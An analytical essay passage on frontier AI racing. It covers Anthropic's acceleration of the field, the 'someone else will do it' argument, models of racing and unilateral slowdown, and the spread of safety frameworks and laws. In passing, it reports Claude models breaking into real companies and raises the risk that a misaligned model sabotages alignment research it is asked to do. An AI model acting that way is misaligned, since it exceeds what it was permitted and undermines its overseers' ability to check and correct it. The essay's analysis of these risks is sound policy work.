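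These figures compare Anthropic with its own past, so they don't measure its marginal effect. Suppose that at the old pace the leading developers were all three years away from some dangerous capability. If only Anthropic has doubled its pace, it arrives after 18 months and brings the danger forward by 18 months. If OpenAI and Google have doubled theirs too, the danger would arrive just as early without Anthropic. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because OpenAI and Google also have strong models to help with research, but pressure from Anthropic may be one reason they use those models so heavily. Moving faster makes a careful developer more harmful in this respect, but also more likely to win the race.

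The findings also affect what a new entrant could do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much researchers' effective speed has risen. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people, and if the two matter equally, researchers' effective speed has to rise by the square of that figure. Allowing for uncertainty and for easy discoveries running out, Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold rise, though this depends heavily on the assumptions above. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain from internal models at about twelvefold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

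If it is even roughly right, researchers who leave a frontier developer to start a new one lose most of their speed, because they no longer have its best internal models. This makes a split less dangerous than it was in 2021, at least at first. The loss of speed also makes it much harder for a careful newcomer to reach the frontier, which is necessary for displacement.

Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers. The redactions limit one way a careful developer accelerates the field, but they also mean outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

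### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Altman's 2015 email rests on an old argument that there is no point in refusing to do something harmful if someone else will do it instead. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known version in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). In his example, George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. An older colleague offers to arrange a job for him in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would pursue the research more enthusiastically.

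If only the consequences count, George should take the job, because a reluctant researcher does less harm than a keen one. Williams objected that this reasoning makes George responsible for what the other candidate would do, and treats his deepest convictions as one more preference to add to the total. Williams thought people are especially responsible for their own actions, and lose their integrity if they must abandon their commitments whenever other people's plans make that the most useful thing to do.

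Even someone who rejects Williams' objection should check the older colleague's facts. If George would do 60 per cent as much weapons research as the keen candidate, his taking the job reduces the expected amount of research only when the chance that the keen candidate would otherwise take it is above 60 per cent. Williams made that replacement certain, but a real founder or researcher has to estimate its probability, and people who want the job have a reason to overestimate it.

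Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred bandits rob a hundred villagers, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit did, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, however small the effect on each victim.

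Small contributions add up, so an engineer or investor is wrong to say that one more contribution to a dangerous technology is too small to matter. This reasoning doesn't apply to George, because if another chemist would do exactly the same work, the total harm is the same whether or not George takes part. But Glover also noted that actions have side effects, such as the example they set for others. An eminent researcher who joins an AI company makes joining look more acceptable to students, and one who refuses may make it look less acceptable.

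The replacement argument works less well for a founder than for George, because George would fill an existing post while a founder creates a new one. "Someone else will do it anyway" holds for a founder only if another founder would start a similar company at about the same time and bring in the same people and money. That may have been true of AI as a whole in 2015, but it is much less obvious of any particular company. Even if someone else would have done the same thing two years later, the founder has brought it forward by two years, which matters a great deal to anyone who thinks safety research needs more time.

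A developer that drops out is more likely to be replaced in a crowded field. If a company leaves a market with ten similar competitors, its customers can move to another within days. The leaders are harder to replace because most of their rivals are months behind. So the argument that someone else would build the same systems anyway tends to be strongest for the developers whose participation matters least.

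### When every entrant thinks it is the safest

A founder may be right that a new company would be safer than its rivals, but if ten developers each consider themselves the safest, at least nine are wrong. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse. Suppose ten potential founders would run equally safe companies, and each estimates their own company's safety advantage with a typical error of ten percentage points. The most confident of the ten will, on average, estimate an advantage of about 15 points when there is none.

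In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026, updated 1 December), Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic, describes how such a belief can survive inside a company. One reason Zarkesh gives for leaving is a loss of confidence that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, which makes it easier to justify weakening a safety principle that might make it lose the lead. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as desirable.

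Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, by giving Chinese developers better models to distil, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. The letter also describes an incentive to think badly of competitors. Zarkesh writes that the more charitable Anthropic becomes about their intentions, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds". Individual employees have a similar incentive, because they would find it very painful to conclude that their work had done harm. Zarkesh recognised the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving.

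The letter is one former employee's judgement, and it contains no estimate of how much slower the race would have been without Anthropic. Faisal (2026), *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, reports that Anthropic declined to comment. Zarkesh also gives the company a lot of credit for its published alignment research, its work on regulation and several recent sacrifices, and believes it is now in an extraordinary position to do good. Someone can believe this and still think its founding was a mistake, because closing a frontier developer today would not undo the acceleration it has already caused.

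Motivated reasoning also doesn't require people to ignore the danger. Nolan reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a warning about catastrophe, important staff members who were staying at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about what they would change by leaving.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, works out what the belief does to a race. Two developers compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if its AGI is safe, which has probability π. If the AGI isn't safe, both developers lose D. The follower wins nothing in either case. Going first is better than following when

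$$\pi V - (1 - \pi)D - I > -(1 - \pi)D$$

The terms containing D cancel, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision. Now suppose a developer believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability π(self) and its rival's with a lower probability π(rival). The gain from going first becomes

$$\pi_{\text{self}}V - I + D\,(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}})$$

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It makes a developer willing to deploy for a smaller prize, and it grows with D, so the developers most afraid of catastrophe have the most reason to hurry. For example, suppose I is 10 and π(self) is 0.9. A developer that thinks its rival is equally safe will deploy once the prize reaches 11.1. If it thinks the rival's π is 0.8 and D is 50, it will deploy at 5.6. If D is 100, it will deploy even when the prize is worth nothing.

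The prize tends to grow as the technology improves, so a developer that accepts a smaller one usually deploys earlier, with less time for safety research. In the model, the chance that an AGI is safe after τ years of research is 1 − e^(−λτ). With an invented learning rate λ of 0.5 a year, that chance is 63 per cent after two years and 78 per cent after three. If two developers each believed they were ten points safer than the other, and both deployed after two years instead of three as a result, the chance of a safe AGI would fall by about 15 points, more than either thought it would gain by winning.

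There are good objections to this model. The saviour premium is a mistake only if the belief behind it is false. If one developer really is much safer, everyone may be better off if it goes first, even somewhat early. The model also assumes that if one developer waits, its rival will deploy instead. D cancels because of this assumption, which is plausible only if the rival won't wait too. *Against racing to AGI* objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so an actor that treats its rival's speed as fixed will overestimate the benefit of hurrying. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's 2025 model, which Tan discusses, mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan answers that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas developers in a race already expect their rivals to accelerate.

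How much the premium should count depends on which developer the careful one would displace. At the end of 2026, the developers most likely to win if Anthropic didn't were OpenAI and Google, whose safety grades are close to Anthropic's, not xAI or DeepSeek. A founder who compares a planned company with the most reckless developer will therefore overestimate the good it could do by winning.

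## Can a careful developer raise the standards of many rivals?

A careful developer that rarely wins the race can still reduce the danger by making its rivals safer. The effect on each rival need not be large. In the earlier example, the newcomer offset its own 1 per cent risk by bringing ten rivals down from 5 to 4.9 per cent each. With only three rivals, it would have to bring each down to about 4.7 per cent. So this reason for competing seems to get stronger as the field grows, even though the newcomer's chance of winning falls.

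But a careful developer rarely influences every rival. Suppose each rival independently has an 80 per cent chance of adopting a good practice. On average, eight out of ten rivals would adopt it, compared with 2.4 out of three, but the chance that all of them adopt it is 51 per cent with three rivals and only 11 per cent with ten. When every developer adds some risk of its own, setting a good example can therefore reduce more risk if there are more rivals. It helps much less with misuse, because attackers can use any developer that didn't adopt the practice.

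### Five channels of influence

The race to the top works through several channels, and a crowded field affects them differently.

The most direct way for a careful developer to raise rivals' standards is to set an example they copy. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators access like that of Anthropic's employees. Within hours, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*. When there are more rivals, more companies could copy a practice like this. However, a company that copies a practice that delays its releases could also lose customers to more competitors. A safety technique can come from anywhere, including a university, but a frontier developer that adopts it adds evidence that a company can use it and still compete.

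Customers can also ask for good practices. When there are more developers, customers can switch more easily, so developers face more pressure to give them what they want. Customers want reliable products, but strict safeguards sometimes get in their way. When a request sets off the biology filter on Anthropic's Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). An update in August cut these handovers by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's own tests. Amodei says that rivals sometimes market their products by pointing to how strict Anthropic's biology safeguards are.

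Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that business customers kept paying premium prices despite a backlash over Anthropic's costs and restrictions. This suggests that customers will tolerate caution in a very good model, not that they demand it. To influence rivals this way, a careful developer probably needs to be at or near the frontier, because few customers would accept extra restrictions on a worse model.

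Staff can compare employers in a similar way. When more developers compete for the same researchers, those researchers gain bargaining power, but a developer that doesn't want to meet their demands can hire people who care less about safety. Being at the frontier helps a developer here too, since many researchers want to work on the best models. In the most visible recent example, a departure put pressure on developers through politics rather than the job market. Jacob Coxon left the industry instead of moving to a safer competitor, and the resignation letter had more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with bringing three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill.

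Regulators can require every developer to do what one company has shown to be feasible. Having more developers weakens this route to higher standards less than it weakens the others, because a law can cover ten developers almost as easily as two, at least within one jurisdiction. Showing that a practice works matters more here than being at the frontier, although companies have a harder time telling legislators that a rule is impractical when a leading developer already follows it.

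A careful developer can lobby for stricter rules, but more rivals usually mean more lobbyists on the other side. In July 2026, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a letter asking the US government to leave open-weight models unrestricted. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei said, however, that he had never advocated banning open-weight models. A frontier developer gets more meetings with politicians than a small one, but it also has more to lose from a strict law.

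### How safety frameworks spread

The safety framework is the best-documented practice to spread from one developer to others. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted mainly of conditional commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model.

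OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed ones. Four more companies joined the commitments later. In March 2025, an updated version of METR's report counted twelve published frameworks, including new ones from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

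| Date | Step | Companies with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI follows | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind follows, and sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | 3 |
| March 2025 | Nine more have published | 12 |
| December 2025 | METR counts again | 12 |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Required of large developers |
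| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect | Required of large developers |

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to the news site The Paypers. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

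In under four years, one company's voluntary policy will have become a legal requirement in three large states. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the California and New York laws and the European Union's AI Act.

### What would have happened without Anthropic

When Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its policy, it assessed how well the first two had worked. It counted the spread of similar frameworks as a success, saying its policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt them within a few months. The timing fits this account, but it also fits the alternative Dubach raises in *Two Anthropics*, that rivals produced similar frameworks because they were all under the same regulatory pressure.

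Developers faced plenty of outside pressure to adopt safety policies. The British government asked leading developers to publish theirs before the summit it hosted in November 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting the same kind of conditional policy in the month that Anthropic published its own. In 2024, California legislators passed a bill that was stricter than SB 53. The governor vetoed it, but the legislators had been willing to regulate before most companies had a framework for them to copy.

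The timing of adoption also suggests that governments mattered a great deal. Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after the Seoul summit, most of them close to the deadline. Adoption then stopped, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) still counted twelve.

Without Anthropic, OpenAI would probably still have published some kind of framework by the middle of 2024, and governments would probably still have asked other companies to follow. Anthropic may have brought the frameworks forward by several months and given them their conditional form, which other companies and legislators could adapt. A few months can matter when models improve quickly. But people who excuse Anthropic's effect on the race by saying that somebody else would have built similar models should discount its good example for the same reason.

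Anthropic was also not the leading developer when its policy began to spread, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was still ahead. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company behind it is at the frontier. The frameworks fit this claim poorly, since a near-frontier developer and an evaluator with no frontier models of its own were enough to start them. But publishing a document demands very little of a rival, and a stronger position may be necessary to spread more demanding practices.

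### Published frameworks and actual conduct

Some conduct changed along with the documents. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for relevant models, including classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for content related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop them, and that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. This is probably the best evidence that the frameworks spread a real safeguard, but only two of the four developers in FAR.AI's test had safeguards that held.

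A developer can also rewrite its framework at any time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them numbered 3.0 or later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before 3.0, still described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause because Anthropic had decided that pausing alone would let less responsible developers take the lead.

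Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the change, but became more positive on a closer reading. Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place, and it had promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. They thought it better for a company to admit that it would not keep a commitment than to leave the commitment in place. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open in return. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a more critical commentary, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Rivals that copy a careful developer's higher standards may also follow it in lowering them.

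People who followed the policy closely disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another replies that the plan had always depended on voluntary policies turning into regulation. If the second account is right, the frameworks mattered mainly as drafts for later laws, and their spread among companies was less important than it looked.

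Anthropic had also hoped that when one of its models reached a dangerous threshold, the company could use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. This never really happened. Its models approached thresholds without clearly crossing them. They came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

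Laws make frameworks harder to abandon, but they may not enforce the most ambitious promises. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and a critic describes it as weaker, with no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. If other developers do the same, the law will hold each developer to a minimum that the developer wrote, and anything more demanding will stay voluntary. The audits in Illinois should at least make it harder for companies to depart from what they publish.

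Version 3.0 also adds a commitment that is close to a written rule for the race to the top. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that it is more effective and the cost is comparable. If every developer promised this, a larger field might even help, because more companies could discover a better safeguard. Because of the cost condition, the rule would do little to promote safeguards that are expensive for everyone.

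### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, was the critic of the compliance framework. His dispute with Amodei began with a leaked draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

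Anthropic's draft AI bill angered safety advocates. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. Anthropic later said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

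On 19 October, Calvin responded to Cimino by listing nine things Anthropic had done over the past year. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list. Four items concerned speed: a team to design its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research, and the use of Claude to lead 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Two concerned weaker rules: version 3.0 of the scaling policy and the compliance framework. The other three were the draft bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins at real companies on a misconfigured test rather than on misaligned goals. Anthropic later retracted that claim.

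Amodei replied two days later. He called the first four ordinary business that predated his call to slow the frontier, and defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them. He also listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer:

- helping to pass SB 53, and arguing for a stronger version of it
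- strict safeguards against biological misuse
- holding back its Mythos-class models
- an essay calling for stronger regulation, including government power to block releases
- a dispute with the Pentagon
- support for export controls on chips
- refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control
- publishing detailed reports on its models
- a plan to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, which shareholders had yet to approve

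Anthropic's decision to delay the release of Mythos is the clearest case of a commercial sacrifice. The company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He said the delay had given companies time to strengthen their systems before attackers could use such models.

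Even in June, Anthropic gave the public only Fable 5, which had strict safeguards, while a few partners got Mythos 5 with some of the restrictions removed. 凤凰网 notes that Amodei gave no figures for the revenue lost or the risk avoided. The delay also held back the release but not necessarily research, since a developer can keep using a model it has withheld to help build the next one. The delay is therefore compatible with Calvin's complaint that Anthropic was racing.

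Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but much weaker evidence for the race to the top, which depends on what rivals do. SB 53, which Anthropic helped to pass, did bind them. But rivals advertise against Anthropic's biology safeguards, and Mowshowitz says that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls. OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6 resembled the Mythos delay, but the US government had asked OpenAI to limit the release.

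The draft bill is probably the most damaging item on Calvin's list for this argument. Federal law can override state law, so the bill could have undone part of what the spread of frameworks had achieved. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) argues that a company that takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary. By that standard, weak lobbying is a more serious failure than a large order for chips. Amodei's defenders can reply that no rival has a better record, but a frontier developer that asks for too little may weaken the law for everyone, because legislators will hesitate to go further than the company known for caution.

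### Developers that didn't follow

Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, six had published no framework when METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba never signed. Most of the important developers of open-weight models outside the United States are therefore not among the remaining twelve signatories.

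The channels that influence American developers have less effect on Chinese ones. Many customers choose open-weight models because they are cheap and have few restrictions. Researchers in Beijing can't easily use a job offer from a careful American company as leverage, and lobbying in Washington can't produce rules that bind Chinese developers at home. State laws with revenue thresholds may also not cover a developer that gives its models away. Chinese developers do copy American ones, but they have a strong commercial reason to copy capabilities and much less reason to copy safeguards that users could remove after downloading the model.

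Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish a framework but hadn't done so by mid-2026. In October, Anthropic said that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. This was about eight months after Anthropic first had a Mythos-class model and four months after the general release. If any organisations used the delay to fix their systems, they are better protected against GLM-5.3 as well, even though Anthropic's example had no visible effect on Z.ai.

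## What does one developer achieve by slowing down alone?

A developer that slows down alone makes its own AI less dangerous but does little to reduce the danger from other developers' AI. In Gan's model of three equal developers, one that slows alone to the pace that would be best for all three achieves about 27 per cent of the risk reduction from a common rule that limits every developer. With ten developers, the same formulas give about 4 per cent.

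### How the model works

Gan follows the industry through a takeoff, the period between the first AI that automates machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer always gives 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research, chooses how much to give to capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. If capability research gets 50 per cent, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Halving that share lengthens the takeoff only to about 22 months, because research has diminishing returns and total computing power doubles every six months.

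Safety knowledge accumulates while a developer slows down, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two thirds. The developer therefore reaches each level with more knowledge, but also spends longer with models that are already dangerous. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay lowers the risk.

A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each of the N developers keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's chances of winning. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

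Now suppose a developer considers arriving a month later. Let V be the amount by which the industry's total hazard would fall if every developer did this. (Hazard is the danger added up over the whole takeoff, and a total of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.) Each developer accounts for one Nth of the hazard, so delaying alone lowers it by only V/N. The developer also pays two costs. Its profits arrive a month later, which costs r, the monthly discount rate. Its chance of winning the prize also falls, which costs κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much timing matters and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Delay is worthwhile if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying by N gives

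$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Gan calls the right side the racing hurdle. If a common rule makes all developers delay together, nobody's chance of winning changes, so V only has to exceed r.

With three developers, r is 0.25 per cent a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The racing hurdle is 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of it. When they race, the developers spend half their computing power on capability research and face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they would spend 0.06 per cent of their computing power on it, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be 6 per cent.

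Adding developers raises both parts of the hurdle. With two developers, the hurdle is 5.0 per cent, each developer spends 11 per cent of its computing power on capability research, and the risk is 53 per cent. With four or five, each spends 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81 per cent.

### When one developer holds back

If one of the three developers slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If the developer slows down less, the effect is smaller, but it is a similar fraction of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

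| Research share of the restrained developer | Research share of its two rivals | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three follow the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Most of the 18-point fall in risk comes from the restrained developer's own AI. If rivals ignored its restraint, the risk would still fall to about 61 per cent, so their reaction adds only about four points to the fall. The small size of this reaction matters because people often defend unilateral restraint (one developer slowing down while its rivals are free to continue) as a way to get rivals to slow down too.

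Rivals may even speed up. When one developer drops back, each of the others has a better chance of winning the prize. In a large field, an extra month's lead then improves that chance by more than it did before, which is a reason to hurry. But a developer that is more likely to win also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to be careful. For small changes in pace, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if

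$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

With two developers, the right side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times the business that each developer keeps anyway. The multiple rises to 15 with five developers and 80 with ten. Equivalently, the prize must make up more than (N − 2)/(N − 1) of the industry's total value, which is half with three developers and eight ninths with ten. Gan's baseline has three developers and a prize worth exactly three times B, so rivals don't react to a very small slowdown, but they do slow down in response to a large one.

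The next table extends the comparison to other numbers of developers. The figures for one developer slowing alone come from a rough calculation with Gan's formulas and baseline values, except in the row for three developers. The row for ten also assumes that ten developers race at the same limit as four or five.

| Developers | Risk if all race | Risk if one slows alone | Risk under a common rule |
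|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 53% | Below 34% | 6% |
| Three | 75% | 57% | 6% |
| Four | 81% | 72% | 6% |
| Five | 81% | 74% | 6% |
| Ten | 81% | 78% | 6% |

With two developers, one can reduce the danger a lot by slowing down, because the other is then almost sure to win and has little reason to hurry. With four or more, the others would like to speed up but are already going as fast as the model allows. Slowing down then lowers only the developer's own share of the danger, which shrinks as the number of developers grows.

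### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan chose most of these numbers to illustrate the argument. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that developers use half their computing power for capability research, then set κ to a value that would lead them to choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest for the prize would have to be if developers raced this hard, but it can't show that they do.

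Starting from a 25 per cent risk gives smaller effects in the same direction. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, and a common rule lowers the risk to 4 per cent. If one of three developers slowed to the common rule's pace and the others didn't react, the risk would fall to between 18 and 19 per cent. Averaged over two ways of doing the calculation, the contest explains 44 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, down from 65 per cent in the baseline. The rest arises because each developer ignores most of the harm that its speed does to the others.

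If the risk is below about 12 per cent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because developers would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a prize. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates aren't for a full-speed takeoff.

In Gan's baseline, the industry's hazard at a given pace is the same however many developers there are, so a new developer only divides it into smaller shares. If each new developer instead brings its own hazard, the racing hurdle peaks at 8.3 per cent with three developers and falls to 7.5 per cent with five. As in Polborn's model, a small advantage is less likely to decide the result against many rivals. Developers may then race less hard as the field grows, but Gan finds that total risk still rises with each added developer, up to the fifth.

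Two features of the model probably make restraint look less useful than it is. In the model, one developer's safety research doesn't protect the others, although a real company could publish its findings. Rivals also choose one pace for the whole takeoff, so they can't start cautiously and see whether the others do the same. But the model also leaves out attackers who can choose the least careful developer's AI, and one developer slowing down would achieve even less against them.

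Gan also considers what would happen if every developer immediately published all its capability findings. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no contest to win. Each developer's research would also move everyone forward, so each would take account of all the danger it added. They would slow to the common rule's pace without being forced to. This is an argument for openness, but only if everyone publishes everything immediately. A developer that published alone would help its rivals. In practice, open-weight releases come with a delay, developers keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out.

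Devoting more computing power to safety research reduces risk less than one might expect if developers can still race. When all three raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing power, they also raise capability research to 75 per cent, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord's audits to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

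### Building a lead and spending it

A developer that is far enough ahead can slow down without being overtaken. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander against stopping unilaterally, describes how safety-minded companies could use such a lead. If there is no global pause, the leading careful companies would stop together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. They would spend that time on alignment research and release superintelligence just before the others caught up. People call this "burning the lead". Alexander thinks it is best to wait until the last moment to stop, because the companies could then use AI on the brink of superintelligence to do the research.

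No developer has a large enough lead to slow down alone for long. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a November 2026 essay by a LessWrong user (CA23, 2026), describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control, pausing until it has used up its lead, and then gambling on using superintelligence to secure the world. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. This forecast seems plausible, because no model since GPT-4 has held the top score on Epoch AI's index for much more than three months. The time available for a pause depends mostly on which developers join it.

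| Who pauses | Closest rivals still moving | Likely time available in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | OpenAI and Google | From almost nothing to about three months |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Meta and SpaceXAI | Less than six months |
| All American developers | Moonshot and Z.ai | About six months, perhaps more |

Unreleased models could make any of these leads longer, while faster progress could shorten them. If everyone moves twice as fast, a rival closes a six-month gap in three months.

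Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much this time could reduce the risk. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause in capability research at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing, would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. By the same formula, a six-month pause would lower it to 57 per cent, a three-month pause to 66 and a one-month pause to 72. These figures apply if the whole industry pauses together, or if the leader's success or failure alone determines the outcome. A leader that pauses while others can still cause a catastrophe reduces the risk by less.

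Alexander would object that a month near the end is much more useful than a month at the start, because better AI makes alignment research faster. If it made the research five times as fast, a month could produce as much safety knowledge as five months do in Gan's model. But the company would be doing this research with its most dangerous models, and a misaligned model might sabotage the work. Some of the takeoff's danger would also have passed by then. The case for using up a lead of only a month therefore depends heavily on whether the company can trust the AI it uses for alignment research.

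CA23 concludes that Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed but gives six arguments in its favour. Probably the strongest is that lasting safety from AI catastrophe is very hard to achieve, and this is one of the few plans that explains how to get there from start to finish. If rivals would race regardless, a careful company that stops today gives up its lead, and the eventual winner may not pause. CA23 also grants that Anthropic's models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday use, that commercial success helps the company influence policy, and that it has probably improved some rivals' safety practices. Influencing policy and improving rivals' practices are reasons to stay near the frontier, but neither requires a long lead.

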